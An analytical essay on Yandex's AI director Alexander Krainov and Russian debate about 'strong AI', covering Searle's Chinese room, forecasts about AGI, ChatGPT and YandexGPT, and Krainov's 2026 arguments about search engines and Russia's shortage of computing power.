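# Alexander Krainov of Yandex on strong AI and the limits of language models

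## Who Krainov is and what "strong AI" means in Russia

Alexander Krainov is the director for the development of artificial intelligence technologies at Yandex, the Russian technology company that runs the search engine of the same name. Yandex also makes the voice assistant Alice and the YandexGPT family of language models, which it introduced in 2023. Krainov speaks often about AI in the Russian press and at conferences, where the phrase "strong AI" (*сильный искусственный интеллект*) comes up regularly. Russian officials and executives mostly use it for machines that match or outdo people at a wide range of work. Philosophers have used it since 1980 for the thesis that a computer running the right program has a mind. A remark about strong AI can therefore be a forecast about technology or a position on consciousness, and these need separate evidence.

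### Career

The fullest outline of Krainov's career is an undated conference biography, ICT Week's *Alexander Krainov*. He began in a scientific team called Supermatrix, where he worked on the computer-aided layout of superconducting matrices. He then became product director at SPIRIT DSP and its subsidiary SeeStorm, working on the compression and transmission of sound and video, speech recognition, videoconferencing, computer vision and 3D modelling. At Yandex he led the development of computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images, for nine years. He then headed the company's Machine Intelligence Laboratory and was responsible for experimental AI products, according to Yandex's *Alexander Krainov*, a speaker page for its 2022 developer conference. He already gave his job as head of the laboratory on the title slide of a February 2019 talk on voice technology, *Голосовые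 технологии* (2019), so his nine years in computer vision must have started by about 2010. He had become director by 27 November 2024, the date of a captioned photograph by Chesnokova (2024) in *The 4th Young Scientists Congress*. He still held the post in late September 2026, when BFM.ru's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США* (2026), a report on Russia's lag behind China and the United States in AI, gave him that title. Outside the company, Math-Net.Ru's *Krainov, Aleksandr Georgievich* lists an affiliation with ITMO University and a seminar talk on machine learning at Yandex in December 2023.

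Krainov has spent his career building products, so he knows first-hand what working systems do well and badly. This probably explains why his arguments can be concrete. In June 2026, for example, TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported his argument that companies with their own search engines will lead in new AI systems. His experience gives him much less of an advantage over other informed people in predicting when general AI will arrive, and no obvious advantage in judging whether a machine can feel.

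### Language models and general AI

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and can then answer questions, write and code. In training, the network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. This penalty is close to zero when *p* is close to one and grows without limit as *p* falls towards zero. An algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. To produce an answer, the program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers usually train the model further on good answers and on problems with checkable solutions. Many recent models, called reasoning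 models, write out intermediate steps before they answer.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can. Definitions differ on whether to compare it with an ordinary adult or an expert in each field, and on whether it must equal people or surpass them. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about present models and still give very different dates for AGI because one uses a stricter definition.

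### Searle's strong AI

The American philosopher John Searle gave "strong AI" its philosophical meaning in a 1980 article, "Minds, Brains, and Programs". He used the term for the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and has other mental states. He contrasted it with "weak AI", which treats the computer as a useful tool for studying the mind. Searle had no objection to weak AI, but he argued against strong AI with a thought experiment called the Chinese room.

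In Searle's thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room while people outside pass him notes in Chinese. He uses an English rulebook to choose which characters to send back, recognising them only by their shapes. The rules are so good that the people outside take his answers for those of a native speaker, but he still understands no Chinese. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, which is to manipulate symbols according to formal rules. Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, whatever the program or machine.

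The best-known objection is the systems reply, which holds that the man is only one component, like a computer's processor, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not know what any of the characters meant. Defenders of the systems reply argue that a second system that understands Chinese might be running in the man's head without his being aware of it. The central question is whether the man's ignorance settles what the whole system understands, and philosophers have not agreed on the answer.

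Searle's argument is narrower than its reputation suggests. He assumes that the machine performs perfectly, so his argument puts no limit on what a program can do. He also accepted that a machine could think, because he regarded the brain as a biological machine and allowed that an artificial one with the same causal powers might have a mind too.

### The Russian usage

In Russian public debate, "strong AI" is usually another name for AGI. Raikov's article *Слабый vs Сильный искусственный интеллект* ("Weak vs strong artificial intelligence", 2020) treats the two terms as equivalent in its abstract, but few engineers who use them would recognise their goal in his description of AGI. He does not regard AGI as a later stage in the development of ordinary AI. He places it in an "informal and non-causal phenomenological space", draws on analogies with quantum physics and optics, and holds that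 releasing its power requires including people directly in the process. On that account, improving language models would not by itself produce AGI.

President Vladimir Putin's definition is closer to the common one. In a December 2024 speech, he described strong AI as technologies that will "surpass humans in key activities", a definition that does not involve consciousness. This is more demanding than AGI in that the machine has to outperform people rather than match them, but less demanding in that a system that excelled at science and engineering might qualify even if it failed at much else that people do.

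The double meaning causes trouble in translation. A follower of Searle who says "strong AI is impossible" means that no program can have a mind merely by running. A Russian executive who says it would more likely mean that no machine will ever do most human work, a claim Searle's argument does not support.

### Timing, capability and mind

Sceptics about AI make at least three different claims, which people often treat as one. The claim about timing is that general AI is not close. The claim about capability is that current models cannot do some particular thing, such as plan a long project. The claim about mind is that models do not think or feel. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false.

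The claim that general AI is a long way off implies that present models fall short of general intelligence somewhere, but not that they fail at any particular task. Suppose language models could already plan long projects and had feelings, but still failed at many other tasks, and a shortage of chips and electricity then held up progress for thirty years. General AI would be a long way off, yet anyone who had said that models could not plan or feel would have been wrong.

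Krainov himself made a claim about capability in 2019, in advice to companies on automating their call centres. He wrote that robots "don't pass the Turing test (yet)" and that companies should not hide the fact that a caller is talking to one. In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge holds written conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Krainov was judging the systems of that year, and his "yet" left open how soon better ones might pass. His claim had no bearing on whether machines have minds, since a newborn baby can feel pain but would fail the test.

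Searle's Chinese room illustrates the claim about minds. If he is right, the room gives flawless answers without understanding them. By the same reasoning, a company could release a program that did every office job as well as people do but had no inner life. That program would be general AI, and there would be very little left that models could not do, but it would still be true that models do not think or feel.

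Arguing from one of these claims to another requires an extra premise, which is often weaker than the claim it supports. "Models cannot plan" implies "general AI is far off" only if engineers will not soon fix the fault, and the fault itself does not show how long a fix will take. "Models do not understand" implies "models will never do this job" only if the job requires understanding and not just the right output. A claim about whether models have minds supports a claim about when general AI will arrive only if general AI is defined as having a mind, and Putin's definition does not require one.

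### What Russian officials and executives have claimed

Putin's definition comes from his speech of 11 December 2024 at AI Journey, the Russian bank Sber's annual conference in Moscow. According to the English transcript, *AI Journey international conference* (President of Russia, 2024), he said that the newest algorithms could reason and use logic. He quoted Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" and said that people had until now regarded reasoning, memory, speech and empathy as basic human characteristics. He added that a growing number of experts expected progress in reasoning to lead to strong AI "in the foreseeable future".

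This is a claim about timing, and it contradicts the sceptics' view. It rests on the claim that models now reason and the assumption that more progress of the same kind will make them surpass people. Putin did not defend that assumption, name the experts or give a year. The line from Descartes brings the language of mind into the speech, but the forecast does not depend on it, since a machine with no consciousness could still surpass people in key activities. The TASS headline *Putin says 'strong AI' may appear soon* made the forecast sound firmer than it was, because it presented an expectation he had attributed to others as his own and added "soon" when he had given no date.

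Putin also had a political reason for raising the subject. He argued that the people who build AI systems put their own values, language and history into them, so Russia must develop its own to keep what he called its "worldview sovereignty". He said Russia had a duty to compete as an equal in the global race to create strong AI, and he cited new models from companies including Sber and Yandex, Krainov's employer, as evidence that it was keeping up.

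Two years later, on 26 November 2026, Putin told the same conference that AI had reached a qualitatively different level of autonomy, as RIA Novosti reported in *ИИ вышел на качественно иной уровень автономности, заявил Путин* (2026). He said that models that had only answered users' requests a couple of years earlier now served, figuratively, as the "brain" of agents. These programs work towards a goal set by a person, plan the work, use other devices, and check and correct their own mistakes. Putin was describing what AI could already do, and in the remarks the agency quoted, he did not forecast when strong AI would appear.

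Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy chairman of Sberbank's management board, had centred his argument on the same restriction in July 2026. In an interview about an exhibition at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, he told the Chinese outlet GeekPark that models "lack the ability to set their own goals", so the task was "not a race for AGI" but practical AI. The interview appears in *Alexander Vedyakhin* (2026), an article from the AI Alliance, through which Russia's large technology, industrial and financial companies cooperate on AI.

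Vedyakhin's premise is about what AI can do, and whether it is true depends on what counts as a goal. An agent that plans its own work sets itself intermediate goals all the time. For example, Vedyakhin said that at the end of 2025 Sber issued a loan to a corporate client with no employee involved between the application and the decision. He can fairly say that people still choose the final purpose. His conclusion is about priorities, and it does not follow from the premise alone, because a company might treat the lack of self-chosen goals as a reason to work harder on AGI or might think AGI does not need them. The harm that mistakes can do supports his position better. He proposed "controlled autonomy" for complex production chains and health care, and would let agents into critical infrastructure only after they had proved reliable on routine tasks. That rule is sensible whether AGI is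 two years away or fifty, and Vedyakhin did not say which he expected. His "not a race" fits poorly with Putin's call to join one, although he may have meant only the high-risk industries he had just been discussing.

Some people in Russia also discuss whether AI could have a mind. In *Когнитивные механизмы больших языковых моделей*, published in a philosophy journal, Martynenko (2025) observed that the high performance of language models had prompted discussion of whether some form of consciousness might arise as they run. His article includes a dialogue with GigaChat, Sber's chatbot. Such a dialogue can show how well a model talks about consciousness, but it is poor evidence that the model is conscious, because the model learned from text by people who often describe their inner lives.

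Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, rejected the possibility in an interview TASS published on 12 February 2026, predicting that AI would never become a living consciousness. "Consciousness can only be living, while intelligence can be machine-based," he said. This is a mind claim about all future machines as well as present models, and it goes further than Searle, who left room for an artificial mind with the causal powers of a brain. Peskov's conclusion follows if only living things can be conscious and no machine is alive. But the two sides dispute the first premise, and he asserted it without argument in the published remarks.

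Peskov also predicted that AI would never replace humans. But he said that intelligence can be machine-based, so his remarks about consciousness don't rule out a machine that does a person's job without being aware of anything. He compared present worries to the uprisings in England against the first machines, which people now consider useful, but those machines were useful largely because they took over work that people had done by hand.

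## What Krainov and Yandex said before and after ChatGPT

### Before ChatGPT

More than eight years before Peskov's assurance, Yandex staff gave Putin a similar one. When the president visited the company's office on 21 September 2017, he asked when artificial intelligence would "consume" humankind. Arkady Volozh, then the chief executive, answered, "I hope it will never happen." TASS's *Yandex forecasts industrial revolution in 2020s* opens with a firmer statement, attributed to unnamed "Yandex members", that AI will hardly ever replace human intelligence. TASS did not mention Krainov, so the remark is at most evidence of the company's view.

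This was a hope rather than a forecast, and neither Volozh nor his colleagues gave a reason for it in the published remarks. Volozh did forecast that AI would soon be in everything around us and that people would take no notice of it. He also expected an industrial revolution in the 2020s, with Russia as one of its centres. The designers of Yandex.Health, a mobile service for consulting doctors online, expected AI to take over from doctors in some phases of treatment once the service had processed enough data. One can expect this and still doubt that AI will replace human intelligence, because a machine may be able to do only part of a doctor's job.

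Andrey Sebrant, a marketing director at Yandex, was less reassuring in a lecture reported by ITMO.NEWS, the news site of ITMO University in St Petersburg, apparently in the same year. He asked why a computer couldn't think for itself, and was impatient with the reply that people have souls and prefrontal cortexes while machines have only silicon. He noted that in 2014 journalists at *Wired* and the *Wall Street Journal* had thought it would take at least ten years for a machine to win at the board game Go. The program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

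The Go example shows that confident sceptics can be badly wrong about what machines will soon do. It is weaker evidence about most human work, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play itself endlessly and learn from the results. Sebrant also cited two musical works. Two Yandex analysts had the idea for an album with lyrics by a neural network, and a Yandex network wrote a melody in the style of the composer Scriabin. He called such work "direct proof" that machines are people's equal partners in intellectual activity. That claim is too strong, because people had chosen the projects and the networks had imitated existing artists.

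In an interview with ITMO.NEWS, apparently from early 2018, Sebrant said it would take years for machines to understand context and meaning as well as words. Alice could keep a conversation going, but she couldn't go back to something said ten turns before. If a user asked Alice to find her husband, talked about fishing for a while and then asked about her husband again, Alice would respond only to the latest question. Sebrant blamed a lack of computing resources. If he was right, Yandex could overcome the problem with better hardware, without a new theory of meaning.

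He also explained that Yandex's search engine turned each query into a list of 300 numbers, which he described as a position in a "space of meanings". None of the 300 dimensions has a name in human language. Searle would call this symbol manipulation without understanding, but a search engineer mainly needs to know whether the method finds the right pages.

In October 2018, Krainov was not yet Yandex's most senior voice on AI. *对话Yandex AI负责人Misha Bilenko*, published that month by the Chinese outlet 机器之心 and based on an American podcast interview, called Misha Bilenko Yandex's head of AI. A remark from that year by "Yandex's head of AI" is therefore more likely to be Bilenko's than Krainov's.

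### Krainov on ChatGPT, March 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Yandex's plan for a Russian counterpart became public on 1 February 2023, according to Russian Search News' *Yandex introduced ChatGPT competitor*. Krainov was therefore discussing a competitor's product when he spoke at a ChatGPT meetup at ITMO University on 28 March. The university's news site, ITMO.NEWS, published its report the next day under the headline "Yandex Director for AI: In a Year, ChatGPT Will Seem Mundane".

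Krainov thought ChatGPT was important, although the headline sounds dismissive. ITMO.NEWS quoted him as saying that in a year people "won't even lift an eyebrow" at what it could do. He then said that it would not become less significant as people got used to it, and that he expected it to affect their lives as much as the invention of the internet had. He thought its importance would come from wide use, which he expected because experts in different fields could think of thousands of tasks for it.

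He was largely right about the surprise. By the spring of 2024, many ChatGPT users were no longer astonished when it wrote a competent essay, although newer models still surprised people. His comparison with the internet is harder to test because he did not say how he would measure the effect or how long it would take.

Neither prediction is about general AI. A person could have agreed with both whether they expected AGI within five years or thought it impossible. Someone convinced that ChatGPT was the first step towards machines that surpass people might have chosen a grander comparison than the internet, but this is weak evidence of Krainov's view, since he was talking to students and developers about one product.

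Krainov also said ChatGPT had succeeded because OpenAI was the first to suggest that users could "simply explain exactly what they need to a model", which he said had taken a great deal of work by text editors. A language model trained only on general text tends to continue whatever it receives. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. To change this, developers have people write good answers to sample requests and train the model on them, using the same −log *p* penalty for each token. This makes a helpful answer a more probable continuation of a request than another question. OpenAI also had people compare the model's answers and trained it towards the ones they preferred, which Krainov's short account did not mention.

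This is how a product builder would explain a breakthrough, and it is probably right about why ChatGPT was so easy to use. It explains what ChatGPT could do less completely, because much of the model's knowledge and skill came from earlier training on general text. It also leaves open how far the method could go. More editing might have brought only small improvements, or larger networks trained the same way might have become far more capable.

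### YandexGPT and the Turing test

Yandex announced on 17 May 2023 that it had added YandexGPT to Alice. Its description of the training closely matches Krainov's explanation of ChatGPT. The network first learned from books, articles and websites, which Yandex's search technology had helped to select from billions of documents. Yandex then refined it on hundreds of thousands of well-written answers, gathered through crowdsourcing and a team of AI trainers. The company said this second stage distinguished YandexGPT from "earlier language models", although Krainov had credited OpenAI with similar work two months before.

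In the announcement, Yandex said that Alice could write text and suggest ideas "nearly as effectively as a human expert" and that YandexGPT answered as clearly as a well-informed person. Yandex published no test results with these claims, and it warned that Alice might make factual errors. It also admitted that Alice did not yet take its previous responses into account, a weakness similar to the one Sebrant had described in 2018. GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, could already keep track of a long conversation, so Alice's poor memory was a limit of that product and no longer of language models in general.

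Dmitry Masyuk, who ran Yandex's search and advertising business, made a bolder prediction in September 2023. As quoted in www1.ru's *Yandex believes that in a few years it will be difficult to...*, he expected that "in a small number of years" people would struggle to tell Alice from a human on most conceivable topics, and that Alice would pass the Turing test. He cited the "explosive" growth in the quality of models' answers. He thought a neural network could already keep up a conversation on an average topic almost better than a person.

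Masyuk assumed that rapid improvement would continue, which was reasonable in 2023 but did not show that it had to. His point about average topics is weaker than it seems, because a judge in a Turing test chooses what to ask and will look for the subjects on which the machine is weakest. The result also depends on how long the judge has and whether the machine is trying to pass for a person. An assistant that readily says it is Alice would fail at once, however intelligent it was.

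Masyuk did not claim that passing would make Alice generally intelligent or give it a mind. He said he felt only "some kind of reverence", not fear, about the speed of progress, and acknowledged risks.

### Teachers and human contact

At the ITMO meetup, Krainov had said that ideally every pupil would have a separate teacher for each subject and a curriculum suited to the pupil's pace. Hiring enough human teachers would be far too expensive, but he said generative networks could make the idea feasible. He thought it was realistic for younger children and excluded higher education.

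He returned to the subject in a talk at a conference on plagiarism detection, summarised in an undated post on Astana Hub, the site of a technology park in Kazakhstan. The talk probably came after ChatGPT's release, because it deals with students who copy ready-made answers from AI services. According to the summary, AI will not replace teachers but will change what they do. They will spend most of their time creating the AI systems that teach students, by supplying the knowledge, preparing the materials and tuning the result. They will also act as mentors, and pupils will still need them where AI is "weak, to put it mildly", for example in everything that involves interaction between people.

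The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear. In both, AI does much of the direct teaching, and the later one adds that people will still build the systems and guide the pupils. Whether this counts as replacing teachers depends on how many teachers schools would still need, and the summary gives no figure. The pupils' age is harder to reconcile. In 2023 Krainov thought AI teachers were most realistic for younger children, who probably depend more on human contact than university students do. If AI is as weak at human interaction as the later talk suggests, a primary school is a difficult place to start. He may have been thinking of the subject matter, which is simpler at that age.

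The summary sets few limits on AI apart from human contact. It predicts that within years software may check free-form answers as accurately as a qualified teacher. It also proposes that schools set aside time for thinking without AI, just as people still exercise despite having cars and lifts. The comparison makes most sense if machines become very good at mental work, since people need no special reason to practise something only they can do. The post even allows that algorithms might do most of the work for people, but holds that people should still be able to think independently.

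The post describes AI as a "tool", but this is weak evidence that Krainov regards language models as mere tools. The word comes from a summary of his talk, not a quotation. It appears in a passage about the future role of teachers, where it refers to software that gives them data on pupils' progress. People could also use a very powerful system as a tool, so the word doesn't imply a limit on how capable AI might become.

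Another Yandex representative, Tigran Khudaverdyan, was more optimistic about AI handling dealings between people. www1.ru's *AI Will Replace Humans in Simple Tasks Within the Next Five Years* (2025) reports his remarks at the St Petersburg International Economic Forum that June. He predicted that within five years neural networks would learn to do simple tasks of this kind, such as calling kindergartens or talking to a car dealer's customers. He argued that AI could already cope with tasks that are hard to reduce to an algorithm and understand what people want.

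Khudaverdyan and Krainov could both be right. Asking a kindergarten about places takes a short call with a clear purpose, while helping a discouraged child over several months requires trust and judgement about that child. Krainov was also describing what AI did badly at the time, while Khudaverdyan was predicting what it would learn to do. Khudaverdyan's five-year forecast looks cautious for simple calls, since Sebrant had said in 2018 that Yandex and other companies had long since begun replacing call-centre operators with robots.

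### Whether ChatGPT changed Krainov's view

Showing that ChatGPT changed Krainov's mind would require his answers to the same question from before and after its release. The closest match concerns the Turing test. In 2019 he wrote that call-centre robots did not pass it "yet", but it was Masyuk who forecast that Alice would pass. Krainov could agree with that forecast without contradicting what he wrote in 2019. He discussed AI teachers twice, but the first time was four months after ChatGPT's release.

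In these statements, from 2019 to the end of 2025, Krainov never gives a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), calls it impossible or denies that language models have minds. He speaks in public often and may have answered such questions elsewhere. His opinion of AGI before ChatGPT is unknown, so the known statements don't show whether his view changed.

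## Krainov in 2026: search engines, computing power and who will lead

### The argument from search

At the St. Petersburg International Economic Forum on 3 June 2026, Krainov predicted that companies with advanced search engines would take the lead in developing new AI systems over the coming years. AI assistants by then routinely searched the web before answering, and he reasoned, according to TASS, that a neural network often has to search for information missing from its training data. He said that search engines are "much more difficult to create than large language models" and that only five global ones exist. He concluded that Google was more likely to lead than Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, or other companies that only develop neural networks.

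Krainov also said that even the most advanced language models would never replace search. He described them as a kind of add-on to a search engine, comparable to its results page. He said AI is now "fighting not with search engines, but with the results page", and that there will always be a search engine underneath.

This is a fair description of how an assistant answers a question about recent events. A model's training ends on a certain date, and later events don't change its internal numbers. If a user asks who won yesterday's election, the model writes a query, which a program passes to a search engine. The engine ranks the matching pages from an index of billions it has already copied. The program adds passages from the top pages to the model's input, and the model predicts its answer from the question and the passages. The user reads a single answer instead of choosing from a list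 of links.

Krainov is probably right that this arrangement will last. No model can read the whole web for every question, and retraining one each time a shop changes a price would be far too expensive. An agent can sometimes skip the search engine and go straight to a site it has used before, such as a railway's timetable, but not when it first has to find out which site holds the answer.

The owners of search engines will not necessarily lead in AI. Every laptop needs a battery, but battery makers do not dominate the computer industry. Search companies also earn much of their money from advertisements on the results page, and Krainov said AI was competing with that page. A search engine could become indispensable to AI assistants while its owner lost users and income to the companies that make the assistants.

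Yandex has its own assistant, so it can try to keep those users. A month after Krainov's speech, it combined its teams into one structure around Alice AI, under Dmitry Timko, and appointed a new head of search, according to CNews' *«Яндекс» объединяет команды вокруг «Алисы AI» и назначает нового руководителя «Поиска»* (2026). The change fits Krainov's picture of an assistant in front and a search engine behind it, although Yandex may have had other reasons for reorganising.

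### Whether a search engine is harder to build

The comparison with language models is plausible if it refers to models of ordinary quality. Anyone can download a competent open model and adapt it. A search engine needs an up-to-date index of the web, which is not available to download, so its owner has to revisit billions of pages continually. The owner also improves the ranking with records of what people click on, which a newcomer does not have.

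The small number of global search engines is weaker evidence of technical difficulty than it looks. In August 2024 a US federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying phone makers and browser companies to make its engine the default. Some potential rivals may have stayed out of the market because they could not reach users, even if they could have built the software.

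Yandex's own history also counts against the comparison, at least for the best models. Mironenko observed in *How Russia is losing the AI race* that Russia has a search engine to rival Google but no generative model that can compete with the latest versions of ChatGPT. If search engines were harder to build at every level of quality, a company that had built an excellent one should have found a leading language model easier to build. Mironenko's explanation is that Russian companies only began to explore language models seriously after ChatGPT's success in late 2022. But Yandex had already published YaLM, a model with 100 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), in June 2022.

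A developer without a search engine can also pay for access to one. When OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT in October 2024, it relied on outside providers, including Microsoft's Bing. Yandex sells developers access to its search results through its cloud service. Krainov's conclusion follows only if owning a search engine gives a company something it could not buy.

Owning a search engine might give a company a more secure supply of search results. Microsoft closed its general Bing search service for developers in August 2025 and directed them to a product tied to its own cloud platform. A company that depends on a competitor for search can face higher prices, worse terms or a refusal. An owner can also redesign its engine for models, which may need long passages of text rather than the short previews that suit people. These advantages are real, but they would matter most if all the other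 suppliers also stopped selling access, and selling search to AI companies is a growing business.

Krainov has an interest in the argument because it implies that Yandex, which owns a search engine, has an asset most AI companies lack. That is a reason to check his facts, but it does not make them wrong. He named Google, not Yandex, as the likely winner, and his opinion about how hard both kinds of system are to build is worth hearing because Yandex has built both.

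### Looking things up and working things out

The comparison with a results page works best for questions whose answers are already on the web, because a model can also produce answers that no page contains.

In "TheoPhysEval", Chandra et al. (October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. The model reached the right final answer on 49 of them, for less than $3 each on average. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers first marked several of the model's answers wrong, but those answers were right, and the model had found errors in the human solutions. A search engine might have helped with the methods, but it could not have found the answers because they were unpublished.

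Even if every future AI system needs a search engine, AGI could still be close. People look up train times and court rulings, and that doesn't mean they lack general intelligence. An AI that could do most intellectual work might use a search engine in the same way. Krainov's June argument is about which companies will lead, and he did not use it to predict when AGI would arrive or to claim that it is unattainable.

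### What would count as winning

Krainov's forecast is hard to test because he was talking about the coming years and did not define winning in his published remarks. Google could have the most users or the highest profits without having the best model.

Even a clear victory for Google would not prove Krainov right about the reason, because Google has other advantages that might matter more than its index of the web. It designs its own AI chips, earns enormous sums from advertising, owns DeepMind and can put its models on billions of Android phones. Comparing Google with other companies that own search engines is more informative. Microsoft has Bing, but it has depended heavily on OpenAI's models. Yandex has an excellent search engine, but by September Krainov was warning that Russia would fall behind.

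### The warning about computing power

Krainov warned that unequal access to computing power would cause Russia to fall behind in AI, BFM.ru reported. He was speaking on 29 September 2026 at the BIS Summit, an annual information-security conference in Moscow. *На BIS Summit обсудят ключевые подходы к безопасности ИИ* (ComNews, 2026) listed him on a panel about the risks of using AI, alongside representatives of the nuclear corporation Rosatom, Alfa-Bank and Kaspersky Lab. Participants agreed that Russia already lagged behind the United States and China in developing and adopting AI, and that a lack of computing power would widen the gap.

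Herman Gref, the head of Sberbank, said that developing Russian AI was very hard in present conditions, and BFM.ru reported the same evening that Krainov agreed. Their agreement is some evidence for the claim, because Sberbank and Yandex compete in AI and have little reason to advertise their weakness to customers. But both companies might benefit if the government helped them obtain chips or build data centres, so Krainov's agreement is not fully independent confirmation.

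At GigaConf 2026, an annual technology conference, Gref said Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and that he feared the lag would persist, according to Govorit Moskva's *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ* (2026). In his view, the winners are now those who can run many experiments in parallel, which takes a lot of computing power.

The arithmetic of training supports Krainov's view. Training a language model takes roughly 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters used for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens, so doubling both quadruples the work. Developers also can't know in advance which changes to a model will help, so they train many trial versions. A laboratory with ten times as many chips can run ten trials in the time its rival needs for one of the same size, then use the best changes in its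 next model.

Maxim Oreshkin, deputy head of the presidential administration, was less worried at the same conference. He argued that adding parameters eventually runs into limits and that how people use models in real work is becoming much more important. That would help a country short of chips, but he also acknowledged that each new chatbot was better than the last. As long as that continues, a company with an older model has to make up the difference by using it better, and its rivals can learn to use their models well too.

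It is unclear whether the gap is growing. In September 2025, industry leaders put Russia about six months behind its global competitors, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025). Gref gave the same figure in 2026, but he compared Russia only with China, whose best models are some months behind the American ones. The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant, because models improve more in six months when progress is faster.

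Some observers think the shortage of computing power stems from a deeper problem. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, argued that technology stagnates in a country where a small circle holds political power. According to bne IntelliNews' summary of his case, *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* (2026), Russia has talented people and has produced competitive online marketplaces and financial technology firms, but fifteen years of stalled institutions have left it without a competitor to OpenAI or the Chinese company DeepSeek.

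China doesn't fit either explanation well. Its political power is highly concentrated, yet it has some of the world's best AI companies, so concentration alone is not enough to cause stagnation. The United States also restricts China's access to advanced chips, so sanctions alone do not explain why Russia is so far behind. China's shortage is less severe, though, because it has a much larger economy and makes some AI chips of its own. Krainov's and Kiselev's explanations can both be partly right, since the sanctions that keep chips out of Russia are a response to its leaders' decisions.

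### Search without the money

Yandex's position makes it hard to accept both the June forecast and the September warning without qualification. In an article of 11 September 2026 on Russia's place in the AI race, BFM.ru quoted Valery Stromov as saying that investment in Alice AI was 20 to 30 times smaller than Western competitors' and that this made it necessary to look for creative solutions.

One such solution, Yandex's experimental model Alice AI Foundation LLM, appeared later that month. Yandex told CNews that it had built the model from scratch and without foreign components. The model has 80 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion of them when it handles a request. Its design, called a mixture of experts, divides much of the network into many small parts, and a selector chooses a few of them for each token. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter used, so the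 model needs about 6 billion operations per token, compared with 160 billion for a conventional network of the same size. The design saves much less memory, because the computer must keep all 80 billion parameters ready in case the selector chooses them.

According to Yandex, the model is good at programming, mathematics and questions in Russian. The 27-fold saving in calculation helps Yandex make better models than it otherwise could, but it does not make up for a 20- or 30-fold shortage of money, because Yandex's competitors can save in the same way. The Chinese company Alibaba released a model with the same two parameter counts, Qwen3-Next, in September 2025.

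The war has also put Yandex's computers at physical risk, a problem that efficient design cannot solve. In October 2026 Yandex was moving its supercomputers to new sites after drone attacks, CNews reported. The company said the machines were undamaged. Yandex's three Top500 supercomputers entered that ranking of the world's most powerful computers in November 2021, before the sanctions that followed the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

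The September warning weakens the June forecast. If a lack of computing power can hold Yandex back even though it has a search engine, then enough computing power may help Anthropic advance without one. Krainov could reasonably reply that search is an advantage when other things are equal, or that the infrastructure behind a large search engine includes data centres that also help to train models. But other things are not equal between Google and Anthropic, and data centres would help Google whether or not it used them for search.

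Gref did not mention search when he described who can build the leading models. Prime's *Греф заявил, что стартапам тяжело конкурировать с крупными ИИ-компаниями* (2026) reports that on the day of Krainov's warning, Gref told journalists at the Moscow Startup Summit that this was work for large companies or for newcomers with billions to invest. Anthropic, founded in 2021, was that kind of newcomer. Gref thought small firms could still compete by building new products on existing models, because they can try many ideas quickly and cheaply.

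Krainov's case for search is stronger for consumer products than for the models underneath them. He said in June that search would remain an important part of consumer systems. Someone in Kazan who asks an assistant for a plumber needs current local listings more than a model that can do theoretical physics. Yandex has the listings, the Russian-language index and millions of users. It could do well in that market with a model six months behind the best, as long as its users do not start wanting things only the best models can do.
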